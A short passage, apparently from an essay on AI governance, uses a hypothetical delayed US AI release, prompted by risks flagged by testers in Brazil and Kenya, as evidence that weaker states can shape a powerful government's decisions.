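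For now, the best available evidence that weaker states have influenced a government is a change to a plan it had already announced. Suppose Washington publicly approved an AI release for 1 March, then delayed it until the developer had dealt with a danger that testers in Brazil and Kenya had reported and American officials had dismissed. If the delay also reduced the United States' lead over China, it would be hard to argue that Washington had wanted it all along.
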